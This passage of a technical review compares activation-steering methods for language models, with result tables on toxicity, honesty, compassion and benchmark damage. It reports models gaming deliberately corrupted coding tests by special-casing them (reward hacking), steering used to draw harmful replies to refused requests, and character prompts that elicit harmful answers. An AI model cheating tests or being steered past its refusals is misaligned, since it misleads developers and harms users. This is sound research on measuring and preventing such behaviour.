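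The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. For every method with a strength setting, Rodríguez and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept the one that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by less than 1. They used another model, Mistral-7B, to measure the perplexity of the output.

| Model and method | Toxic output (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
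|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| ITI-C | 0.74 | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 5.57 | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 1.60 | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
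| Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

In the paper's main result, Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama. It easily beat ActAdd, but ActAdd takes its vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts instead of averaging over a dataset. ITI-C, which adds a vector taken from a linear classifier, came much closer. On Gemma it cut toxicity by a factor of 5.6 and lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.5 points, while Linear-AcT lowered it by 1.8 points.

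Mean-AcT, which stands in for CAA and the other mean-difference methods, matched Linear-AcT. On Gemma, Mean-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.7 and raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.23, compared with 0.81 for Linear-AcT. On Llama, the two methods were nearly tied. The rescaling step, which should prevent overshooting, therefore gave no measurable protection in this test and may have done some harm on Gemma.

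Where the methods steered mattered much more. On Llama, both did best when they edited the output of the attention steps, and MMLU fell by less than one point. When they edited the feed-forward steps, toxicity fell less, and MMLU fell by 4.6 points with Mean-AcT and 3.4 with Linear-AcT.

Rescaling did better in other tests. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the overlap among 1,000 generated continuations on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (all identical). The unsteered model scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, Mean-AcT 0.140 and ITI-C 0.144, so Linear-AcT preserved the variety of the output slightly better than a shift alone. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by 0.9 points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama, though its MMLU scores were slightly lower. ITI-C trailed Linear-AcT by 1.5 and 3.1 points when its strength was chosen to keep MMLU about as high.

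The best evidence for a natural strength comes from an experiment that made Gemma write about seven concepts, such as football or clouds. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often near λ = 1, in a median of 87% of the texts, and the output's perplexity under Mistral-7B was 8.5. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5. ITI-C peaked at about 5, where its effect and perplexity were similar to Linear-AcT's. Rescaling made a good strength easier to find, but a tuned additive vector did no more damage for the same effect.

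Strengths above 1 quickly worsened Linear-AcT's output and also weakened the concept. This may be because, under the formula, high strengths can erase differences between texts. In the first example, with ω = 0.5, setting λ = 2 turns all three source values into 9, which removes every difference between the three texts in that coordinate. Addition at the same strength gives 8, 9 and 10, so the average is just as far off target but the differences remain. Linear-AcT therefore has a more convenient default strength, but above that default it can erase information faster than addition.

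### Fitting all layers together: LinEAS

AcT fits each layer's map without regard to its effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, proposed LinEAS, which uses the same kind of map but trains every layer's ω and β together. For one coordinate, the loss is

(1/n) Σ (ũᵢ − ṽᵢ)²

where ũ₁ to ũₙ are the steered source values in sorted order and ṽ₁ to ṽₙ are the sorted target values. In the first example, the loss is 0.17 for addition and 0 for the affine map. LinEAS sums this over all coordinates and steered layers, then lowers the total by gradient descent. If a change in layer 3 makes layer 20 drift away from its target, the loss rises.

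The toxicity experiments used 1,000 prompts of the kind used for AcT and a harder set called TET. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for fitting, LinEAS produced a lower percentage of toxic output on TET than Linear-AcT for three of four models, though the gap was wide only on Gemma. With 1,024 sentences of each kind, most of LinEAS's lead disappeared.

| Model | Linear-AcT, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | Linear-AcT, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
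|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 13.88 | 12.70 | 11.61 | 12.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.76 | 4.02 | 6.08 | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 11.08 | 12.09 | 9.39 | 9.49 |
| Qwen 7B | 16.04 | 15.39 | 13.60 | 13.92 |

LinEAS's remaining lead on Gemma came with more damage than Linear-AcT caused. In the larger-data test, Wikipedia perplexity was 15.82 with LinEAS and 14.85 with Linear-AcT, and MMLU scores were 51.28 and 52.36. ITI-C, which adds a vector, did better than both on toxicity and perplexity on this model. It reduced toxicity on TET to 2.68%, with a perplexity of 14.65 and an MMLU score of 52.04. On the other three models, it reduced toxicity less than either method.

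LinEAS is less sensitive than Linear-AcT to the choice of layer. With 32 sentences of each kind, editing the normalisation layers with Linear-AcT raised DeepSeek's toxicity on the easier prompts from 4.30% to 5.62%, while editing the same layers with LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. An optional penalty lets LinEAS leave most coordinates unchanged. On Qwen 7B, steering only about 1% of them reduced toxicity about as much as steering all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. This is good evidence that unnecessary edits caused much of the damage, regardless of the form of the map.

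The comparison also included mean-difference addition, under the name CAA, but only at a strength of 1, with no search for a better value. Editing only the middle layer left toxicity on the easier prompts about the same or slightly higher. Editing every layer severely damaged the models. With 32 sentences of each kind, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 53.03 to 26.86, about what guessing would give, and DeepSeek's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.49 to above 1,000.

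This failure probably comes from adding the full mean difference at every layer rather than from the lack of rescaling. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the mean difference at layer 6 includes most of the one at layer 5, so adding both counts much of it twice. Mean-AcT also shifts activations without rescaling them, but it fits each layer after steering the earlier ones, so it adds only the difference that remains. A fair test of CAA would have tried smaller strengths on all layers or larger ones on a single layer.

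Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for concepts such as fishing and elephants, then applied two of them in sequence. The second map received activations that the first had already moved, so they no longer resembled the source set. Linear-AcT put a single concept into 82% of texts on average, but it put both into only 1.3%, and some of those texts were barely readable. LinEAS with the penalty put both concepts into 19%.

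### Different shifts for different clusters: CHaRS

All of these maps treat the source activations as a single cluster. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept often forms several clusters. Harmful requests, for example, fall into groups by subject, and one shift may not suit them all. Suppose that, along one coordinate, the source activations form two equally large clusters centred on 0 and 10, and the target activations form two equally large clusters centred on 2 and 14. The overall means are 5 and 8, so addition moves every source activation by 3, which puts the source clusters at 3 and 13 instead of 2 and 14.

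Their method, CHaRS, works in four steps:

1. It divides the source activations and the target activations into K clusters each and finds their centres, aᵢ and bⱼ.
2. It solves a small transport problem to decide what share Pᵢⱼ of the activations should go from source cluster i to target cluster j, where a pairing costs more if the centres are further apart.
3. It computes a steering vector for each pair, vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ.
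4. For each new activation h, it averages these vectors, giving more weight to source clusters that lie close to h, and adds the result:

h′ = h + α Σ wᵢⱼ(h) vᵢⱼ

In the example, activations near 0 shift by less than 3 and activations near 10 shift by more than 3. With K = 1, the formula is plain mean-difference addition. CHaRS therefore adds a vector that depends on the activation, and it doesn't rescale anything. When Abdullaev and colleagues let each cluster have its own spread in each coordinate, the results didn't improve, which they think may be due to limited data.

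The toxicity test compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT but not with mean-difference addition. On Qwen2.5-7B, toxic output was 1.80% with Linear-AcT and 1.03% with CHaRS, the 43% reduction that the paper highlights. It fell from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama 3 8B and from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma 2 2B. The paper's figures show a small loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT, although its text states that there is none. On Llama, CHaRS raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.68 over the unsteered model, while Linear-AcT raised it by 0.15. The other two models show the same pattern, and MMLU was 0.2 to 1.1 points lower on all three. The perplexity of the output itself was about the same for both methods. The results table gives only one setting per method, so a stronger Linear-AcT setting might have closed some of the toxicity gap with a similar loss of general ability.

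A second test compared CHaRS with plain addition on 104 harmful requests that the models would normally refuse. On each of the seven models, CHaRS got harmful replies to between 1 and 7 more requests than addition did. Its average score on five shortened benchmarks stayed within one point of addition's, so it had more effect for about the same damage. On Gemma 2 9B, the average was 71.1 without steering, 51.4 with addition and 52.3 with CHaRS.

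But the developers' comparison probably favours CHaRS somewhat. Its scores for two of the Qwen models equal the best results from sweeps over the number of clusters (K), while addition, which is the case K = 1, was tried only once. The same sweeps suggest that the transport step may contribute little. On Qwen2.5-7B, pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour got harmful replies to 98 of the 104 requests at its best number of clusters, and optimal transport got them to 99.

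## The case for changing only activations that cross a threshold

Plain addition and most matching maps also edit activations that need no correction. Covariance matching, for instance, did far more damage when Singh and colleagues applied it to every activation than when they applied it only to those closer to the toxic mean. If unnecessary edits cause much of the damage, one remedy is to set a limit on the activation's component along the steering direction and change only the activations that cross it.

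*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why changing only activations that cross a threshold should do less damage. First, a small edit is less likely to push an activation outside the range where the model normally works. Second, a limit fixes in advance how far the component can go, so there is a smaller range of activations to check for bad behaviour. Third, editing fewer tokens gives fewer chances of a side effect, which matters most in long outputs. Suppose each edited token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of derailing an output of 80,000 tokens. The chance of derailing the output would be 55% if every token were edited, but 4% if only 5% of them were.

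### Floors and ceilings

Let v be the steering direction, with length 1, let p = v·h be the activation's component along it, and let τ be the threshold. A *floor* raises any component below τ to τ, and a *ceiling* lowers any component above τ to τ:

floor: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p) v
ceiling: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ) v

Both edits go by the name *activation capping*. A floor suits a behaviour that the model should keep up, and a ceiling suits one that it should avoid. In the toy space where v is the first axis, a threshold of 2 has these effects on two tokens:

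| Edit | Token at (3, 4) | Token at (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Ceiling at 2 | (2, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Addition of 3 | (6, 4) | (2, 4) |

The floor and the addition have the same effect on the token whose component was too low, but the addition also doubles the component of the token that was already high enough.

Capping can erase differences between tokens. A floor of 2 raises components of −1 and −5 along v to the same value, so later layers receive the same component for both tokens, whereas addition would keep them 4 apart. If the floor is above nearly every component, almost all tokens end up with the same component and capping is no longer selective. Capping can protect the output only if the threshold separates the tokens that need steering from those that don't.

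### The Assistant Axis study

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a floor to keep chat models from leaving their usual helpful character. They computed the mean activation when a model answers as itself and subtracted the mean when it fully plays other characters from a list of 275, such as a ghost or a bard. The result, the Assistant Axis, is an ordinary mean-difference vector, and only the way they applied it was new.

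To set the floor, they measured the component along this axis in 912,000 responses, some in the model's normal character and others in different characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with keeping benchmark scores high. The average reply in the model's normal character also lies near the 25th percentile. Many ordinary replies therefore probably fall slightly below the floor and get a small push, so this version of capping limits the size of unnecessary edits more than it avoids them.

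Capping one layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several adjacent layers at once. After trying different positions and widths, they chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They applied the cap at every token.

The test of the floor used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would answer a harmful question. Without steering, these prompts got harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The floor reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts getting harmful replies.

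They tested for damage on 541 problems from IFEval, 1,400 from MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 1,000 from GSM8K, and all 171 from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. The chosen settings caused no overall loss on the four benchmarks, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

This result is good but probably slightly inflated. Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings using the same tests they reported. They also ranked settings by the sum of the changes on all four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. None of the four directly measures fluency.

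A bigger limitation here is that the researchers compared capping only with the unsteered model. They did try addition along the same axis on the same kind of prompts, and it also made harmful replies much less common, but they report no benchmark scores for it. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary of the study that they developed capping because constantly steering models toward the Assistant "risks hurting their capabilities". That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The results show that capping can have a large effect with little loss of capability, but not whether a well-tuned addition could do the same.

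Lu and colleagues also tested a slightly different direction, the main axis of variation among the characters. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Capping along it prevented fewer harmful replies and lowered benchmark scores more, especially for Qwen. They attribute part of the drop in scores to different software, which generally gave scores 2–3% lower. The software doesn't obviously explain the weaker effect on harmful replies, so the choice of direction probably matters for capping as it does for addition.

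### Three rules for pushing a token

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did compare selective edits with addition. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations with and without a behaviour, and used its weights as the steering direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, this was nearly the same as the mean-difference direction, with an average cosine of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. The classifier also supplies a boundary m between the two groups. They tested three rules for changing the component p:

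- *Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient* (SwFC) is plain addition. It sets p′ = p + αΔ for every token, where Δ is the gap between the two groups' average components.
- *Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) sets p′ = μ₊ + ασ₊ if p is below m. Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the component in replies that show the behaviour.
- *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* (StMP) sets p′ = p + 2α(m − p) if p is below m. At α = 1 this reflects the token to the other side of the boundary.

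StTP and StMP don't change tokens above the boundary. They differ most for a token just below it, which StTP moves to the target and StMP barely moves. With the boundary at 2 and α = 1, StMP moves a component of 1 to 3 and a component of −3 to 7. With α = 0.5, it moves both to the boundary, so the floor is a special case of StMP.

Herbster and colleagues chose much higher strengths than that. For honesty, they ran StMP at α = 4, which takes the same two components to 9 and 37. They ran StTP at α = 36, so its target was 36 standard deviations above the mean. Those standard deviations are for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do, but the push is still very large. Neither rule is designed to keep an edited token within its normal range, so any advantage over addition must come mostly from leaving other tokens unchanged.

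In the main test, a system prompt told the model either to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive toward someone in distress. Steering had to restore honesty or compassion. A judge model scored the behaviour and the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. For each rule, Herbster and colleagues looked for the layer and strength that restored the most behaviour while keeping at least 90% of the coherence that the model has with a good prompt. They then ran MMLU with the same steering switched on. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

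| Behaviour and rule | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Honesty, SwFC | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty, StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty, StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion, unsteered | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| Compassion, SwFC | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion, StTP | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion, StMP | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

StMP stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score for both behaviours, while addition lost about 13 points for one and 7 for the other. But StMP also restored less of each behaviour, particularly honesty, and addition at a lower strength would have lost fewer points too. StTP's effects were closer to those of addition. It did somewhat less damage than addition on both measures for compassion, but lost more on MMLU for honesty, about 16 points.

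Herbster and colleagues attribute the honesty result to the position of the boundary. On Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions falls near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP pushes its activations all the way to the target even though the text needs no correction. StMP moves activations near the boundary only slightly, which probably explains why it lost so much less. The problem didn't appear on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP lost only 0.6 points with honesty steering.

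The clearest result in favour of selective edits is also on Qwen, where they increased compassion more than addition did and caused less damage. StTP and StMP scored 77 and 78 for compassion, while addition scored 71, and all three kept coherence at 95. Both selective rules stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered MMLU score, and addition lost more than that. For honesty on the same model, however, addition restored far more of the behaviour, scoring 80 to StTP's 66 and StMP's 54.

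Herbster and colleagues later tested the rules on toxicity, a behaviour that hadn't influenced the rules' design. The three rules had fairly similar effects on Llama. Addition raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, StTP raised it to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. They then used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares steered and unsteered replies to everyday requests, and a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. StTP stayed between 44% and 51% at all strengths, and StMP between 49% and 53%. Addition fell to 37% at its weakest setting and to 6% at the strength that gave the non-toxicity score of 85.0.

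That gap is very large, but the toxicity scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, so they don't describe exactly the same edit. AlpacaEval also favours selective rules, because everyday requests rarely draw toxic replies. StTP and StMP therefore have little to correct, while addition pushes every token. This is a fair test of a safeguard that stays on all the time, but a weaker test of the damage to replies that need steering. Coherence on those replies was 90.5 with addition, 93.9 with StTP and 91.4 with StMP.

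Longer conversations are better evidence about steered text. Over ten turns with a distressed user, coherence declined with addition but held up with StTP and StMP. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with addition, rose less with StTP and stayed flat with StMP. At these settings, addition again had a slightly larger effect on compassion in the single-turn test, but that gap is probably too small to explain the difference in repetition.

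### Addition and capping along the same direction

Meek and colleagues tested ceilings, floors and addition on *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing special cases for them. They also gave it the original tasks, with correct tests, to check for lost ability.

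Their mean-difference direction separates reasoning in which the model decides to cheat from reasoning in which it declines to. They lowered the component along this direction at layer 35 on every reasoning token, using either a ceiling or a fixed-size addition. A second direction separates reasoning that cites a set of written rules against cheating from other reasoning. They raised the component along this second direction, using either a floor or an addition. The table shows some of the settings they tried, with results as percentages of 60 runs.

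| Direction | Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cheating | Ceiling at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cheating | Ceiling at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cheating | Ceiling at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Cheating | Addition of −2 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Cheating | Addition of −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Cheating | Addition of −8 | 0 | 77 | 70 |
| Rules | Floor at 10 | 20 | 62 | 78 |
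| Rules | Floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Rules | Addition of 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |

For the cheating direction, the two edits can be compared at nearly equal effect. A ceiling at −8 and an addition of −2 both cut cheating to 3%, and the model then solved 77% and 72% of the original tasks, respectively. The difference is three runs out of 60, and the 90% interval for the unsteered rate alone spans 65% to 83%. Stronger settings of both edits eliminated cheating, again with no clear difference in ability. For the rules direction, the floors prevented less cheating than addition and produced fewer honest submissions, with no clear gain in ability.

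Meek and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly to make honest completions more likely. Adding the vector removed cheating at three strengths, and the model solved 77% of the original tasks on average. With ceilings, cheating fell to between 0% and 3%, and the model solved 66% on average. But they trained a separate vector for each method, so the different directions may explain some of the gap.

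Addition also did slightly better on 309 written requests that invite cheating outside programming. A judge marked outputs as degenerate if they were too broken to use, and 4% were degenerate without steering. With trained vectors, addition at one strength cut cheating from 42% to 12%, with 6% of outputs degenerate, while the strongest ceiling cut it to 18%, with 8% degenerate. Along the rules direction, addition resulted in 27% cheating and 3% degenerate outputs, compared with 30% and 7% for a floor.

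Capping was meant to protect the output by changing the activations less than addition does, but in these experiments the smaller change made no measurable difference to the output's quality. This is probably because addition was already almost harmless at the strengths needed, so capping had little damage to prevent. In the experiments by Herbster and colleagues, addition lowered MMLU scores by 7 to 13 points, which left much more room for a selective rule to help. Meek and colleagues studied only one model, with few runs per setting, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage for either edit.

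### Thresholds on unfamiliar text

A threshold protects ordinary text only if that text falls on the right side of it, which can depend on the subject. Meek and colleagues found that components had a different distribution outside programming, so they set aside 91 examples to choose new settings. They raised the floor along the rules direction, for instance, from at most 16.5 to 40. Addition also needed new strengths, but with the wrong threshold, capping loses the property that is supposed to make it safe, which is that it leaves ordinary text unchanged. StTP's large loss on Llama came from a similar mismatch between the boundary and ordinary text.

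Language has a similar effect. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked the published floor for Qwen 3 32B, which Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. They had the model answer 50 translated questions in its normal character in 31 languages, and measured the average component along the English Assistant Axis at the capped layers. Only the English average was above the floor, so applying the floor would push the activations of normal replies in the other 30 languages. The push would be largest for the languages with the least text on the web, because their averages were furthest below the floor.

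The direction itself also varies between languages. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each language, and its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili. Two independent English versions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so chance variation explains little of the spread. Machine translation, which no native speaker checked, might explain some of it.

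Yoo and colleagues didn't test the floor in other languages, so nobody knows yet how much the extra changes to activations would damage the replies. Those changes could help, since models are generally easier to talk into harmful replies in languages with little training data. But the four benchmarks that showed no loss under capping don't cover those languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each language.

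## The case for keeping addition and choosing its direction and strength well

In several of the comparisons so far, including those for LinEAS and CHaRS, researchers tuned the new method more carefully than they tuned addition. If a better layer, strength or direction for addition would have closed the gap between the methods, the new formula was unnecessary. One can test this by using only addition, varying those three choices, and checking whether the results change as much as they do between methods.

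### AxBench

The usual starting point is *AxBench*, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. They steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 toward 500 concepts, at two layers of each. For every concept they had 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. They tried 14 strengths on ten everyday requests, using five to choose the strength and the other five to score it. The table gives the average overall score out of 2 for some of the methods.

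| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edit to activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier's weights | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector (trained) | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation using a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction. The main finding was that simpler methods beat these features, and that asking for the concept in the prompt beat every form of steering.

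The last five rows matter more here. All five methods add a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations and differ only in the vector, yet their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543. Wu and colleagues trained the ReFT-r1 vector so that adding it makes texts with the concept more probable, and so that its dot product with an activation shows whether the concept is present. It scored more than twice as high as the mean difference. It also had the highest concept grade at any given relevance grade, so its lead doesn't come only from stronger steering.

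The choice of layer mattered about as much. Mean-difference addition scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. On the larger model it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. A new method compared with addition only at layer 31 would therefore have been tested against a baseline with about half the score addition reached at layer 20.

The supervised steering vector's very low score may partly reflect badly scaled strengths. Wu and colleagues set the strength by multiplying a chosen factor by the vector's largest detection score, and they scaled every vector except this one to length 1. The linear classifier is a clearer case of a poor direction. It detected concepts about as well as the mean difference did (0.940 against 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it steered much worse.

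This test probably put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it, in reply to a different mix of requests. The mean difference therefore includes the difference between the two models' writing styles, which steering adds along with the concept.

Sparse-autoencoder features ranked low in 2025 partly because they were poorly chosen. When *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to pick and label them, they scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark.

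*AxBench* doesn't settle whether addition damages output more than the alternatives do. It included no rotation, transport or affine-matching method and no benchmark of general ability. Replies stopped at 128 tokens, so repetition had little time to develop. Many of the concepts were close to single words or symbols because they came from automatic labels of sparse-autoencoder features.

### Choosing the strength under a limit on damage

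Raj takes the mean-difference vector as given and asks how strongly one can add it before the model loses ability. The experiments cover seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model chooses between two answers, and the behaviour score is the probability that it gives the one showing the behaviour.

Raj first chooses the layer, based only on behaviour. Raj quickly tests every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and finds the one with the widest gap between the two. Raj then fully tests each layer in a nine-layer window centred on that one, at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and picks the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

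Only then does Raj measure ability, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a passage). For each strength α and benchmark k, L(k, α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is allowed if

min over k of L(k, α) ≥ −ε

where ε is the permitted loss. Suppose a strength lowers MMLU accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +0.5, and does better on the other two tests. It passes with a limit of 3 points but fails with a limit of 1, even though the measured loss is below 1. Of the allowed strengths, Raj takes the one with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if none helps, and then tests it on new questions without any further tuning.

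Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases. A setting passes on new questions if its effect on behaviour is still clearly above zero and the results on all three benchmarks again stay within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

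The effect on behaviour was much more stable than the ability scores. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the tuning data and by 12.4 on new data. With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit on ability.

Many of those 15 failures may be noise. If steering changed whether the model answered correctly on 3% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the lower end of the interval would be nearly a point below zero. A harmless setting could therefore pass one test and fail the next. Raj also notes that the strict limit is sensitive to sample size. A limit of 3 points is more informative, and most settings passed it.

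Raj tested whether the direction mattered by replacing the learned vector with three controls. The first was a random vector of the same length. The second came from the same examples, but with the "behaviour" and "no behaviour" labels swapped at random within each pair. The third was a random vector scaled until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did. All three had almost no effect on the behaviour. The third control is the most relevant to damage because it shows that two vectors can change predictions on unrelated prompts equally even though only one of them steers the behaviour.

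The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. A researcher who reused a good Llama layer on Qwen2.5 would therefore test addition at the wrong layer.

Staying within the limit on three benchmarks didn't prevent losses on school mathematics and Wikipedia text. Cross-entropy on Wikipedia text rose with relative strength (rank correlation 0.82), so a weaker setting would probably have raised it less. Some written replies also never ended, which none of the multiple-choice tests could have caught. On Llama 3.1, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, this happened on 7 of 24 prompts when steering away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering toward hallucination.

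Raj tested no rival method, so the study can't show that addition does less damage than rotation or transport. It does give a procedure for tuning addition fairly, though it may understate what addition can do. Raj chose the layer before looking at the model's ability, so another layer might have given nearly the same effect with less damage.

### Removing unrelated variation from the direction

The strongest evidence for better directions comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They argue that a mean difference also captures incidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as topic, style or length. If most of the "surprised" examples are about travel, adding their mean difference will push the model toward travel as well as surprise. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), removes these incidental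 differences by comparing the target concept with several other concepts.

Let μₜ be the mean activation for the target concept and m the average of the means for all the concepts. CCS starts from the difference

δ = μₜ − m

For each concept i, it computes a matrix Sᵢ, the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over that concept's activations h. It then combines them:

A = Sₜ − r · (average of Sᵢ over the other concepts)

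For any direction u of length 1, uᵀAu is the average squared component of the target's activations along u, minus r times the same quantity for the other concepts. It is large where the target stands out and low or negative where every concept varies. CCS takes the k directions at right angles to each other that have the largest total (the leading eigenvectors of A), puts them in the columns of a matrix W, and keeps only the part of δ that lies within them:

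v = WWᵀδ

Suppose the first coordinate tracks surprise, the second tracks topic, and δ = (3, 4). Adding δ would change the topic more than the surprise. Let the target's activations have variances of 1 and 4 around their mean, and let the other concepts have average squared components of 1 and 50, with no correlation. With r = 1 and k = 1, the result is v = (3.8, 1.1). The topic coordinate falls from 80% of the vector's length to 27%.

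The rest of CCS is ordinary addition at a single layer. It scales v to length 1, multiplies it by a fixed fraction of each activation's norm, and adds the result to that activation.

Xenos and colleagues tested this explanation by planting a confound. For ten *AxBench* concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The cosine between δ and the topic direction reached 0.85, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The projection, which doesn't need topic labels, reduced the cosine to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543, recovering most of the loss. Deleting the topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583 but requires the labels.

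### One additive vector against more complex edits

In the main experiment, Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models and four tests. Besides *AxBench* and TruthfulQA, they steered toward personality traits and emotions. For those two tests, the score is the strongest expression of the trait, from 0 to 100, at any strength where fluency and relevance both stay above 85. With full tuning, CCS had the best score of any steering method in all 12 combinations of model and test. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

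| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean-difference addition | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Angular Steering | 82.1 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| CCS | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On *AxBench*, CCS beat mean-difference addition by 0.36 to 0.47 points, depending on the model. The researchers used the same code for both, with the same layer and grid of strengths, so the whole gain comes from the direction. Applying the projection to an ordinary mean difference, without the average over all concepts, already added 0.28 to 0.36 points.

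This result supports addition, because one added vector beat a transport map and a rotation. But it counts against the plain mean difference, which many papers use as their only example of addition. If that vector contains topic and style, a rival method's better result doesn't show that adding vectors is harmful. The rival methods might also improve with a cleaner direction. Xenos and colleagues didn't try rotating activations toward the CCS vector, so their experiment doesn't show which operation is best once the direction is good.

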